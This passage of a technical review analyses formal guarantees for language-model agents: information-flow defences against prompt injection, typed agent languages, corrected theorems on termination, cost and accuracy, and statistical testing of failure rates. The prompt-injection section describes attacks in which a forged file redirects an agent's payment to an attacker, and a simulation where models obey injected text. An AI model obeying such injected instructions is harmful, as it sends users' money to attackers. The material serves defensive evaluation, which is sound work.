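| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 ± 23.4 | 71.1 ± 7.7 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 ± 21.4 | 72.2 ± 7.4 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 30.0 ± 8.1 | 0 of 231 |
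| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 41.5 ± 7.9 | 0 of 357 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori matches CaMeL without policies, within the confidence intervals, and completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. With only 16 tasks, the intervals without attacks are so wide that even those for scores of 75 and 37.5 percent overlap. Under attack, where the results are more informative, Randori clearly outperforms CaMeL with policies. But with MiMo-v2.5 its completion rate was almost 13 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL without policies, and the two intervals barely overlap, so enforcement may well have reduced task completion. The comparison is also less exact than it appears in the table, because some of CaMeL's runs did not finish and Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies.

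The attack counts are limited evidence about the labels, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the program for the user's task would not normally call. Since the agent writes its program before it reads any untrusted data, these attacks generally fail even without labels. Two of them succeeded against CaMeL without policies. In both runs, the task was to follow the instructions in a file, and CaMeL had written a program that accepted an instruction for each of its tools. On the other 47 combinations, Randori with GPT-5.2 withstood 139 of 141 attacks (95 percent interval: 90 to 99.8 percent).

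In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's program endorsed the details from the file, as the task required, and the money went to the attacker. This is consistent with the theorem, which places no limit on the influence of a value that the program has endorsed. A system that tracks only where data comes from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file.

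The researchers also ran the test on the other two models with endorsement switched off. Without endorsement, the calculus blocks this attack but also blocks the legitimate version of the task. In runs without attacks, task completion fell from 75 to 62.5 percent for Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent for MiMo-v2.5.

### Testing a guarantee that should hold for every model

If the model in a benchmark run ignores the attacker's instructions, the run doesn't test the policy enforcement. When Zhou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's Slack tasks, four recent models resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case, in which any model call that read an attacker's text received that text as its only instruction. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This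 experiment is more relevant because the guarantee is supposed to hold for a model that obeys the attacker.

Enforcing the policies reduced task completion, though. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 523 of 735 tasks without policies and 351 with them. When there was no attack, it completed 18 of 21 tasks without policies and 10 with them. CaMeL with the same model fell from 15 to 5.

Part of this loss comes from label creep, the spread of labels to more and more data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents dividing up a task, without using a language model, and measured how many tool calls ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer messages passed through other agents. Even the best arrangement for each task could not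 prevent the loss, and they conclude that such systems need some way to remove labels. Their simulated agents never forget anything, so the results are probably too pessimistic for programs that can fork and clear a conversation.

### Designs that constrain effects with types

Several other projects describe effects in types, but with less proof so far. *ETAS* (2026) presents a language whose types bound an agent's actions, which ordinary input and output types leave out. Its prototype supports only part of the design. *LLMEffect* (Sen, 2026) proposes security labels for data that enters a model call, a type discipline that model output must satisfy before it can reach a dangerous operation such as a database query, and a limit on how often an agent may repeat its steps. It outlines an implementation but proves no theorem. Pact, another small language, treats an agent's plans as typed programs.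 When a model produces a new type, workflow or policy during a run, Pact checks it against the surrounding program before using it.

Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, describes plumbing, a language for connecting agents. Each agent is a closed box with typed inputs and outputs, and the compiler checks that every connection fits before the system starts. In one example, a first agent writes a job application letter from a CV and notes, a second checks its facts, and a third judges whether it is persuasive. Waites points out that the wiring keeps the third agent from seeing the CV, where other systems would put an instruction in a prompt.

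The wiring keeps the CV from reaching the third agent directly, but the second agent sends the third a record that contains free text, and a model that copied half the CV into that text would still satisfy the type. Noninterference would require the system to track the CV's contents through the second agent's reply. In another example, two agents debate a question while a third lowers their temperature each round. The compiler can check that the temperature reaches both debaters, but Waites leaves open whether lowering it makes them agree.

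## Which theorems about model pipelines prove less than they appear to?

Two more papers from 2026 use the lambda calculus to prove theorems about whether a program that calls language models will stop, what it will cost and how often it will be right. Some of the theorems hold as stated. Others depend on a condition that appears only in the proof, and one of the main conclusions is wrong. The counterexamples and recalculations below are not in either paper, and neither paper seems to have been corrected as of December 2026.

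### Types that accept any string

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines λA, a typed language for agents. Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file that names a model, a prompt, some tools and a limit on the number of steps. Liu's compiler turns such a file into a λA program. A typical agent runs a loop called ReAct. In each step, the model reads the text so far and chooses a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds its result to the text. The loop ends when the model chooses a tool called `terminate`.

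Every model call in λA has the type Str → Str, so it takes and returns a string. Under Liu's type safety theorem, a well-typed program either returns a value of its declared type or stops at a guard, which is a check the developer has added. A chain of model calls is also declared to return a string, so "Please give her the money back" satisfies the theorem as well as a proper refund decision does. The types also can't detect agents in the wrong order, because they allow an agent that translates emails to run before or after one that classifies them.

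The proof also assumes that a classifier returns one of the labels listed in the program. Suppose the shop uses a model to sort emails into "refund" and "complaint", and the model replies "not sure". According to Liu's own overview, a program without a default branch then stops with a routing error, an outcome the type safety theorem doesn't include. The shop's notation handled such replies with the marker "malformed".

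Liu assumes that model calls are deterministic, as if temperature zero always gave the same answer, and leaves random replies for later work. To support this assumption, Liu reports that 72 percent of the configurations that set a temperature set it to 0.3 or less. But answers can still vary at those temperatures, and on real servers they can vary even at zero.

Type safety and the step limit hold for any reply, so they don't depend on this assumption. It matters when somebody uses the calculus to simplify a program. If calls are deterministic, querying the model twice and paying only when the answers agree is equivalent to querying it once, so an optimiser could delete the second call. On a real server, that would remove a check that sometimes catches an error.

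### Loops that call themselves twice

λA writes a loop with a step limit of n as fixₙ. Its rules are, in slightly simplified notation:

```
fix₀ e v  →  v
fixₙ e v  →  e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v
```

Here e is the body of the loop and v is the current text. The body receives a copy of the loop with a limit one lower, and calls that copy to continue. Liu counts each use of the lower rule as one unfolding. When the limit reaches zero, the loop returns whatever text it has.

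Liu's theorem is that for every n, e and v, the loop stops after at most n unfoldings, provided that each model and tool call returns. The proof uses induction on n, and at one point Liu relies on the body calling its copy at most once. The theorem doesn't contain this restriction, and neither does the typing rule, which only requires the body to turn a function from τ to τ into another such function, for some type τ. The following body does that and calls the copy twice:

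```
twice  =  λself. λx. self (self x)
```

If U(n) is the number of unfoldings, then

```
U(0)  =  0
U(n)  =  1 + 2 · U(n−1)
U(n)  =  2ⁿ − 1
```

A limit of 3 allows 7 unfoldings, and a limit of 20 allows 1,048,575. If the body makes one model call per unfolding at one cent each, a run that uses all the unfoldings allowed by a limit of 20 costs $10,485.75, whereas Liu's cost bound for such a loop is $0.20.

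Ordinary programs have bodies like this, such as one that cuts a long document in half and calls itself on each half. That program still stops, because the copies nest at most n deep, so only the number in the theorem is wrong. The number is right for the ReAct agents that Liu's compiler produces, because their body takes one step and then continues at most once. Liu could repair the theorem by adding that condition, or a typing rule that lets a body use its copy only once.

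Liu reports that the proof assistant Coq has accepted 43 proofs about λA, including one of termination, and that five more are unfinished. The counterexample rules out a proof of the printed bound for every body, but not a proof that the loop stops. Outsiders can't yet see which statement Coq has checked, because Liu plans to release the code only on publication.

With the condition added, the theorem is useful to the shop. If an agent can issue one refund per step, a limit of 20 steps and a cap of $200 per refund keep the total for one email at or below $4,000, whatever the model replies. The shop can use a timeout to ensure that every call returns something. It should also check how the loop ended, because an agent that runs out of steps returns its unfinished notes, which have the same type, Str, as an answer.

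### Twenty cents or forty

Liu's cost theorem calculates an agent's maximum cost by multiplying the step limit by the price of the most expensive call. With a limit of 20 steps and a price of one cent, the maximum is $0.20. The proof assumes one call per step, but the theorem counts both model calls and tool calls, and a ReAct step makes one of each. In a later test of the theorem, Liu allows a ReAct agent two calls per step, which raises the predicted maximum to $0.40. The $0.20 bound is correct if tools are free, but the agent can exceed it if a tool call also costs a cent.

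We can't tell from the tests which bound is correct. Liu recorded the calls of five programs, and none made more calls than predicted or more than its step limit. For example, a research agent with a limit of 20 steps made 15 calls, against a prediction of 40.

The price of a call isn't constant either. Providers charge by the token, and the text in a ReAct loop grows with every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the 20 prompts contain 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, but a developer who multiplies the first prompt by 20 expects only 20,000. The theorem gives a safe figure only if the developer enters the price of the longest prompt the loop could send. Liu's software can also retry a step that fails a guard, and the calculus doesn't include these retries. A shop that needs a firm limit would do better to add up the actual charges and refuse the next call when the budget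 can't cover it, as the monitor did with payments.

### A sound linter with many false alarms

A linter is a program that looks for likely mistakes in code or configuration files without running them. Liu derived one from the rules of λA. For instance, it reports an error if a loop has a step limit of zero, because such a loop returns its input unchanged. Liu ran it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub, and it reported at least one error in 786 of them (94.1 percent).

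Most of these agents were probably not broken. More than half of the files were for CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python, so the linter found no `terminate` tool in the file. Liu then read the code around 50 errors from other frameworks. In 27 cases the field really was missing, and in 23 the Python code or an environment variable supplied it. The linter's precision, the share of its errors that were real, was 54 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 67. For empty prompts it was only 39 percent. The sample is slightly puzzling because it contains 14 errors about step limits, while Liu's results for all 835 files list only one.

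Liu next added a program that searches the Python code for the missing fields. It ruled out 22 of the 23 false alarms, raising precision to 96 percent. On a larger sample of 175, precision rose from 51 to 100 percent, but the program also ruled out one real omission.

Liu also proves a soundness theorem, which states that every error the linter reports is a genuine defect. A precision of 54 percent is consistent with this theorem because the defect is in the λA program that the compiler derives from the configuration file, and no theorem connects that program to the agent the framework runs. Liu acknowledges that such files have no formal semantics and supports the translation with tests rather than a proof.

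One step of the soundness proof is false for language models. Liu argues that a model call with an empty system prompt has an output distribution of maximum entropy, which would make all replies equally likely. But a model without a system prompt still responds to the user's message in the usual way.

The linter nevertheless finds real omissions. After Liu made it recognise the ways each framework can stop a loop, 88 of the 835 files still had neither a `terminate` tool nor any alternative. Liu also deleted or emptied fields in ten working configurations, and the linter detected all 42 faults without a false alarm. Both results depend on a good list of things to look for, which the calculus helped Liu write.

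### Splitting a long text

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window, and it often becomes less accurate well before the window is full. Recursive language models, an earlier design, have the model write code that splits a long text and calls the model on the parts. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replace this code with a fixed program called λ-RLM. In simplified form, it is

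```
solve(P)  =  M(P)                                  if P has at most τ tokens
solve(P)  =  combine(solve(P₁), ..., solve(Pₖ))    otherwise
```

where M is the model and P₁ to Pₖ are k pieces of P. A piece short enough to go straight to the model is a leaf.

Suppose the shop has 128K tokens of customer emails and wants to know how many report a broken lamp. First, one model call picks the type of task from a menu, which determines how the program combines the partial answers. With k = 2 and τ = 8K, the program then halves the text four times. The model counts the reports in each of the 16 leaves, and ordinary code adds up the counts.

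The theorems about λ-RLM rest on five assumptions.

- A1: The model finishes in bounded time on any input that fits in its window.
- A2: All the other operators always return a result and are deterministic.
- A3: A longer prompt never costs less than a shorter one.
- A4: The model's accuracy, A, does not increase as prompts get longer.
- A5: If the partial answers are right, combining them gives the right answer with some probability A⊕ above zero.

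The developer can establish A2 by examining ordinary code. Roy and colleagues call these operators pre-verified, but the README of their code repository, lambda-calculus-LLM's *λ-RLM*, lists Python code and benchmarks and mentions no machine-checked proofs. A4 and A5 introduce the probabilities A(τ), the leaf accuracy, and A⊕, the reliability, without establishing how large either is.

### How many calls λ-RLM makes

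The termination theorem is that λ-RLM always stops and makes exactly

```
N  =  kᵈ + 1 calls,   where d = log_k(n/τ), rounded up
```

for a text of n tokens. The broken-lamp count takes 2⁴ + 1 = 17 calls. The argument for stopping is sound. Each split makes the pieces shorter, so they all eventually fit, and A1 and A2 cover the rest. Since the fixed program chooses the splits, no reply can make it run on. A recursive language model that writes its own code has no such guarantee.

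The word "exactly" is correct only for some tasks. For searches, the program looks at the beginning of each piece and drops the pieces that seem irrelevant. If it splits a text once into five pieces and keeps two, it makes three calls, while the formula gives six.

Summaries need more calls than the formula gives, because the model also has to combine the partial summaries. If the shop wanted a summary of the emails, merging 16 partial summaries in pairs would take up to 15 more calls, for a total of up to 32. Using the model to combine summaries also conflicts with the paper's definition of combining as a deterministic function.

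Even rounding can change the count. With leaves of at most 8 tokens, a text of 17 tokens splits into pieces of 9 and 8, and only the first needs splitting again. The program makes three leaf calls, but the formula gives four.

A corrected theorem would give an upper bound that includes the calls for combining, and developers could still compute it before the run. The cost theorem already has room for them. With C(τ) as the price of a leaf call and C⊕ as the price of combining k answers, it is

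```
T(n)  ≤  (n·k/τ) · C(τ)  +  C⊕ · (n·k − τ) / (τ·(k − 1))
```

In the broken-lamp count, ordinary code does the adding, so C⊕ is almost zero and the bound is the price of 32 leaf calls. The program makes only 16, so the bound holds but is loose. For the summary, C⊕ must include the price of a model call.

### An accuracy theorem that assumes accuracy

Roy and colleagues' accuracy theorem, for a text that needs at least one split, is

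```
accuracy  ≥  A(τ)^(n·k/τ) · A⊕ᵈ
```

The proof requires every leaf and every combining step to be right. If the model counts correctly in 95 percent of leaves, all 16 counts are right with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. The printed bound is lower, 0.95³² = 0.19, because it rounds the number of leaves up to 32. The 95 percent is an input to the theorem, so the shop can't use the theorem to find out whether the model counts correctly. The guarantee is conditional, like the 2 percent figure for wrong refunds.

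Multiplying the probabilities also requires the leaves to fail independently, which the proof sketch assumes but the five assumptions don't include. Independence is doubtful, because a model that counts scratched lamps as broken will probably do so in many leaves. The chance that all 16 counts are right might then be higher than 0.44. If nothing is known about the dependence, the leaf accuracy only guarantees a chance of at least 1 − 16 · 0.05 = 0.2, and with 20 leaves it guarantees nothing.

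According to a well-known argument, language models must fail at long outputs. If each token has an independent chance e of an error that the model can't undo, the chance of T correct tokens is (1 − e)ᵀ, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats whether errors are independent and whether they are irrecoverable as empirical questions.

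The accuracy theorem also includes too few combining steps. The example has 15, and the cost theorem includes them all, but the accuracy theorem multiplies by A⊕ only once for each of the four levels. At a reliability of 0.99 per step, the combined reliability is 0.96 for four steps and 0.86 for 15 independent steps.

For the broken-lamp count, setting A⊕ to 1 may be wrong even though the combining step is addition. If a cut between two pieces splits an email, the total may include the report in that email twice or not at all, even when the model counts correctly in each piece.

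Searches can also fail because the program decides which pieces to drop based on a preview of each, a tenth as long as the leaf limit. With leaves of 8K tokens, the preview is about 800 tokens, or little more than 1 percent of each half after the first split of a 128K text. If the relevant passage comes after the preview, the program may drop it before the model reads it. No assumption covers this loss, because A4 is about the model and A5 is about combining.

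### How an exponential became a power law

Roy and colleagues assume that a model's accuracy falls exponentially with length when it reads the whole of a very long text directly. They conclude in a corollary that the accuracy of λ-RLM falls only as a power law even in the worst case, which would be a much slower decline.

To obtain the power law, they rewrite the probability that all leaves are right. Let A be the leaf accuracy, and let n/τ be an exact power of k, so that there are kᵈ = n/τ leaves. Then

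```
all leaves right:       A^(kᵈ)  =  A^(n/τ)
Roy's expression:       (n/τ)^(log_k A)  =  (kᵈ)^(log_k A)  =  Aᵈ
```

A^(n/τ) and Aᵈ are different quantities. The exponent in A^(n/τ) grows in proportion to the length of the text, so accuracy falls exponentially. Aᵈ is the probability of one success per level, as if each level had a single leaf. The appendix gives a full proof of only the exponential bound and no separate proof of the corollary. The table assumes a leaf accuracy of 0.95, k = 2, leaves of 8K tokens and perfect combining.

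| Text length | Leaves | Levels | All leaves right | Roy's expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 128K | 16 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 1,024K | 128 | 7 | 0.0014 | 0.70 |

The mistake also affects the software design that the paper describes. The planner, which chooses how to split the text, tests whether Aᵈ · A⊕ᵈ reaches an accuracy target, which Roy and colleagues set to 0.80 in their experiments. If the model's window is 8K tokens, the planner would accept the plan for the broken-lamp count at 0.81, although the chance that every count is right is 0.44. In the experiments, none of the nine models reached 80 percent on any of the four tasks.

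By the paper's own formula, splitting doesn't improve the worst case at all. Roy and colleagues model direct accuracy as A₀ · ρ^(n/K), where K is the window, A₀ is the peak accuracy and ρ is a decay factor. Using the same formula for the leaves gives

```
one direct call:          A₀ · ρ^(n/K)
all leaves right:         (A₀ · ρ^(τ/K))^(n/τ)  =  A₀^(n/τ) · ρ^(n/K)
```

Since A₀ is at most 1, the lower line is never larger than the upper one. With 16 leaves and a peak accuracy of 0.99, the lower line is 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 times the upper one. Under exponential decay, every extra token reduces accuracy by the same factor, whether it belongs to one long prompt or to many short ones.

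Splitting can still be useful. Accuracy may fall faster than the formula assumes once a prompt is long, and a model can't read anything beyond its window. Many tasks also tolerate some wrong leaves. If the shop only wants to know whether broken lamps are more common than late deliveries, a few miscounts may not matter. For a question that depends on a single leaf, Roy and colleagues give an accuracy of A(τ) at any length. That is correct if the program keeps the right leaf and ignores false findings from all the others, but with 128 leaves, any of the other 127 could produce one.

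An average over many tasks can follow a power law even when each task follows an exponential. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this for repeated attempts at a problem, where the power law comes from how difficulty varies between problems. Something similar could happen with λ-RLM. If leaf accuracy were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average chance of getting m leaves right would be 1/(m + 1), which is roughly a power law. But this requires an assumption about the mix of tasks, and Roy and colleagues' corollary assumes a fixed leaf accuracy.

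### Two pieces or five

Another theorem in the paper is that splitting into two pieces always costs the least. But the proof minimises an upper bound on the cost, and the split that does this may not minimise the cost itself. Consider a text five times as long as the leaf limit. Splitting it into five takes five leaf calls and one combining step. Repeated halving takes three levels, with eight leaf calls and seven combining steps. The input tokens are the same in total, but halving needs three more replies and six more combining steps. Five pieces are cheaper even if, as the theorem assumes, combining five answers costs two and a half times as much as combining two.

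In their own worked example, Roy and colleagues split a text of 131K tokens into five pieces. They also tested choosing the number of pieces at random between 2 and 100, which reduced one small model's accuracy from 48.3 to 31.5 percent, and they present this as support for the theorem. But when they explain the loss, they give two pieces as an example of too few. The experiment suggests that the number of pieces matters, but it doesn't support splitting the text into two.

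### What the experiments support

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with ordinary recursive language models on nine open models and four tasks: finding facts in a long text, drawing conclusions from the whole text, finding matching pairs, and answering questions about code. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons and faster in all of them, by a factor of three to six on average depending on the task. With Qwen3 8B, average accuracy rose from 13.8 to 35.7 percent.

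The gain from λ-RLM was largest for the models that had the most trouble writing their own control code. It won all 12 comparisons for the weakest models, 11 of 12 for the middle group and 6 of 12 for the strongest. The strongest models did particularly well without it on the code questions, where they could write programs suited to the repository. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the advantage may well be smaller for current ones.

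Some individual results are uncertain. The code task had 23 questions, so one answer is worth about 4 points, which is more than the smallest difference on that task (2.6 points). The 36 comparisons also reuse the same questions, so they are not independent. But the pattern across models is fairly consistent, and it is good evidence for fixed control code. That evidence does not depend on the paper's theorems.

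Qwen3 8B with λ-RLM beat Llama 3.1 405B reading the text directly, by 35.7 to 27.2 percent. Roy and colleagues say this validates the power-law scaling result, but it is not evidence for it, because the comparison changes both the model and the method, and both figures are averages over texts of different lengths. Distinguishing a power law from an exponential would require measuring the same system's accuracy at several lengths to see how fast it falls.

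### Questions to ask about such a theorem

A reader can discover most of these problems without redoing a whole proof.

- Does the theorem still hold if every model call returns the worst possible string? If it doesn't, the conclusion depends on an assumption about the answers, and somebody has to test that assumption.
- Does the proof use a condition that the theorem leaves out? Phrases such as "at most once" and "independent" often mark the place.
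- Do the paper's own examples satisfy the assumptions? An algorithm in an appendix may contain a step that the theorem ignores.
- What does the formula give for two calls or three steps? One can count such small cases by hand.
- What does it give at the size the reader needs? An accuracy of at least 0.0014 is a valid lower bound for a very good system and for a very bad one.
- Does the theorem limit the quantity itself, or only an estimate of it? The best choice for one may be a poor choice for the other.
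- If a proof assistant has checked the theorem, what exactly is the checked statement, and who has compared its definitions with the software that will run?

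## Can testing give a model call a probabilistic contract?

The accuracy theorem for λ-RLM took the model's accuracy on short texts as given. Somebody has to measure such a number, and a probabilistic contract states what the measurement should establish. It consists of a distribution D of inputs, a predicate Q (a condition that each output either meets or doesn't) and a maximum failure rate ε:

```
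if x comes from D and y comes from f(x), then
    Q(x, y) holds with probability at least 1 − ε
```

The owner's claim that at most 2 percent of refunds are wrong becomes a contract once the owner specifies which emails it covers and who decides whether a refund is wrong.

### How many tests a bound needs

Suppose the model fails on a share p of the emails in D, and the shop tests it on n emails chosen independently from D. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below ε, the shop needs enough emails that a model with a failure rate of ε would pass at most 5 percent of the time. With δ = 0.05, this means

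```
(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ,    so    n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)  ≈  3/ε
```

| Failure rate below | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure doesn't rule out a contract, but it makes the test longer. For the 1 percent bound, the shop needs 473 trials if one of them fails.

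The 95 percent applies to the test procedure. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of emails has a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 trials. If the owner tries 20 prompts and each has this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, so the owner has to choose the prompt before running the test. The owner also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the results look good will sometimes stop after a lucky streak.

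The trials must also be independent. Running one email 299 times shows only how much the answers to that email vary. 299 replies from ten long conversations are not independent, because each reply depends on the text before it. The owner could count each conversation as one trial instead.

Most of the shop's effort would probably go into judging the answers. At one minute per email, staff can check 299 decisions in five hours. Three million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

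### Failures too rare to measure

A failure rate of 1 percent may be acceptable for small refunds, but not for software that controls an aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

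Repairing each bug as it appears doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to data from an experimental program and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that bugs causing the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

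Such strict targets can be reasonable, because even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure in 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. More elaborate analyses don't solve the problem either. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

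Engineers have tried to reach very low failure rates by having several programs vote. Suppose three models each get 1 percent of refund-or-reject decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.03 percent of cases. If all three models misread the same emails, the majority is wrong in 1 percent of cases. If errors always occur in pairs, it is wrong in up to 1.5 percent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence predicts. Tests can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because a joint failure that occurs once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in 100 years of testing.

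Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the billion-mission target requires 1.32 years of testing. The shop could run many emails through its model in parallel, but its staff would still have to judge the results. For losses that must almost never happen, a cap in ordinary code is much more practical than a test.

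### Adding up the failure rates of several steps

Suppose the shop's pipeline makes five model calls, and each fails at most 1 percent of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 5 percent, however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance is at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If all five calls fail on the same emails, it is at most 1 percent. Shared failures therefore make a pipeline more reliable when every step has to succeed, although they make a majority vote less reliable.

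The chances of a misleading test result also add up. If five statements each have 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all five hold is only 75 percent, or 77 percent if the tests are independent. To restore 95 percent for all five, the shop needs 99 percent for each, which takes 459 trials per step without a failure, or 2,295 in total. This bounds the whole pipeline's failure rate at 5 percent. The owner could get the same bound, with the same confidence, by running the complete pipeline on 59 emails without a failure.

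Testing steps separately can still be worthwhile, because the shop may be able to replace some tests with proofs or retest only a step that has changed. But each step's failure rate has to hold for the inputs it receives in the pipeline. Suppose one call summarises the email and the next makes a decision from the summary. If staff wrote the summaries used to test the second call, the result may not apply to summaries written by the model, which might leave out that the customer has already received a replacement.

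If D is the distribution of inputs in the test and D′ the one in use, then

```
failure rate on D′  ≤  failure rate on D  +  d(D, D′)
```

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same set of inputs. If 10 percent of the model's summaries are of a kind that staff never write, d is at least 0.1, and a bound of 1 percent becomes one of at least 11 percent. The owner can avoid this by testing the second call on the first call's real outputs, but then a change to the first call means retesting the second.

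### Measured and assumed components in ScenicProver

In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present a tool that combines tests, proofs and assumptions into one bound, and they try it on a simulated car and a simulated drone. A run satisfies one of their contracts if the guarantee G holds or the assumption A fails. The resulting probabilities can therefore be misleading. If A holds in only 1 percent of runs, a component that always violates G still satisfies the contract 99 percent of the time.

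Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁, at confidence c₁, and another with probability at least p₂, at confidence c₂. The tool then concludes that

```
both hold with probability at least  p₁ + p₂ − 1,
at confidence  c₁ · c₂
```

The first line is the union bound. The second requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

The car must stay more than five metres behind the one in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear weather. If the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35 percent of the scenes, so Vin and colleagues could spend all eight hours of simulation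 on the others.

They found that the distance reading was accurate in at least 95.59 percent of runs. Combining this with a figure of 99 percent for the brakes gave a lower bound of 94.59 percent for the whole car, at 99.8 percent confidence. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same amount of testing gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent.

Only part of this bound comes from measurements. Vin and colleagues assumed the 99 percent for the brakes, the accuracy of the speedometer and the manufacturers' guarantees. The drone example relies even more on assumptions. Its bound of 99.81 percent is based on 3,718 scenes without a failure, but the tool simulated only 1,738 of them. It counted the other 1,980 as successes because a proof covers them, and that proof relies on assumed contracts for the sensors and the drone's movements. Simulation alone gave a bound of 99.61 percent, from 1,752 runs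 without a failure.

In the car example, adding the figures is valid because both refer to complete runs of the same simulated system. A figure for the brakes from a test track might not apply to the roads in the simulation. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulated and real systems to future work.

The shop could divide its work in a similar way. If a rule in code correctly handles 60 percent of the emails, staff only have to test the model on the remaining 40 percent. If the model's failure rate on those emails is below 1 percent, the overall failure rate is below 0.4 percent.

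### A three-layer architecture for agents

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts for agents that act in the world. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms in a care home to check on the residents and bring water if needed. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's wishes and the home's rules before the robot moves. Another uses sensors to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. A third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves.

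They argue that fewer than three layers can't be enough, because the information for these checks becomes available at three different times. That is a good reason to check at each of those times, but a less convincing argument against a single component, because they count a component that makes all three checks in turn as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries.

Their bounds also contain a mistake. For illustration, they assume that the layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, that each pair fails together with probability 0.02, and that all three fail together with probability 0.004. The union bound gives 0.77, and the exact probability that all three work is

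```
1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) + 3 · 0.02 − 0.004  =  0.826
```

The formula that Bensalem and colleagues present as a lower bound omits the last term and gives 0.830, which is more than the exact value. If each pair of layers failed together with probability 0.05, the formula would give 0.92, although the system can't be safer than its weakest layer, at 0.90. Since all three layers can't fail together more often than any two of them, adding only two of the three pair terms gives a valid lower bound, which is 0.81 in the original example.

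They also calculate this probability by multiplying conditional probabilities, 0.95 · 0.94 · 0.96 = 0.857. This method is also exact, so it should give 0.826 too. The results differ because the inputs are inconsistent. If the first two layers fail together with probability 0.02, the second works in 0.87/0.95 = 91.6 percent of the cases where the first works, not 94 percent.

These errors don't affect the case for checking at several stages, but they show how easily a composed probability can look more certain than it is. Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification and say nobody yet knows how to estimate all the inputs for a language model agent.

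### Conformal prediction

The tests so far measure the failure rate of a fixed program. Conformal prediction starts from a chosen failure rate and withholds enough of the output to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to statements by language models in 2024. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes their procedure, which the shop could apply to its letters to customers:

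1. Collect n past emails with correct reference answers, and have the model answer each email.
2. Split each answer into separate claims, such as "the lamp arrived on 3 May".
3. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by comparing it with other answers from the model.
4. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim.
5. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate.
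6. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

With 99 emails and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee requires the 99 old emails and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. The highest false score in the new answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no higher than the threshold with a probability of at least 90 percent, and in that case the filter removes every false claim. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general range of this probability for conformal prediction, from 1 − α to 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 90 to 91 percent here.

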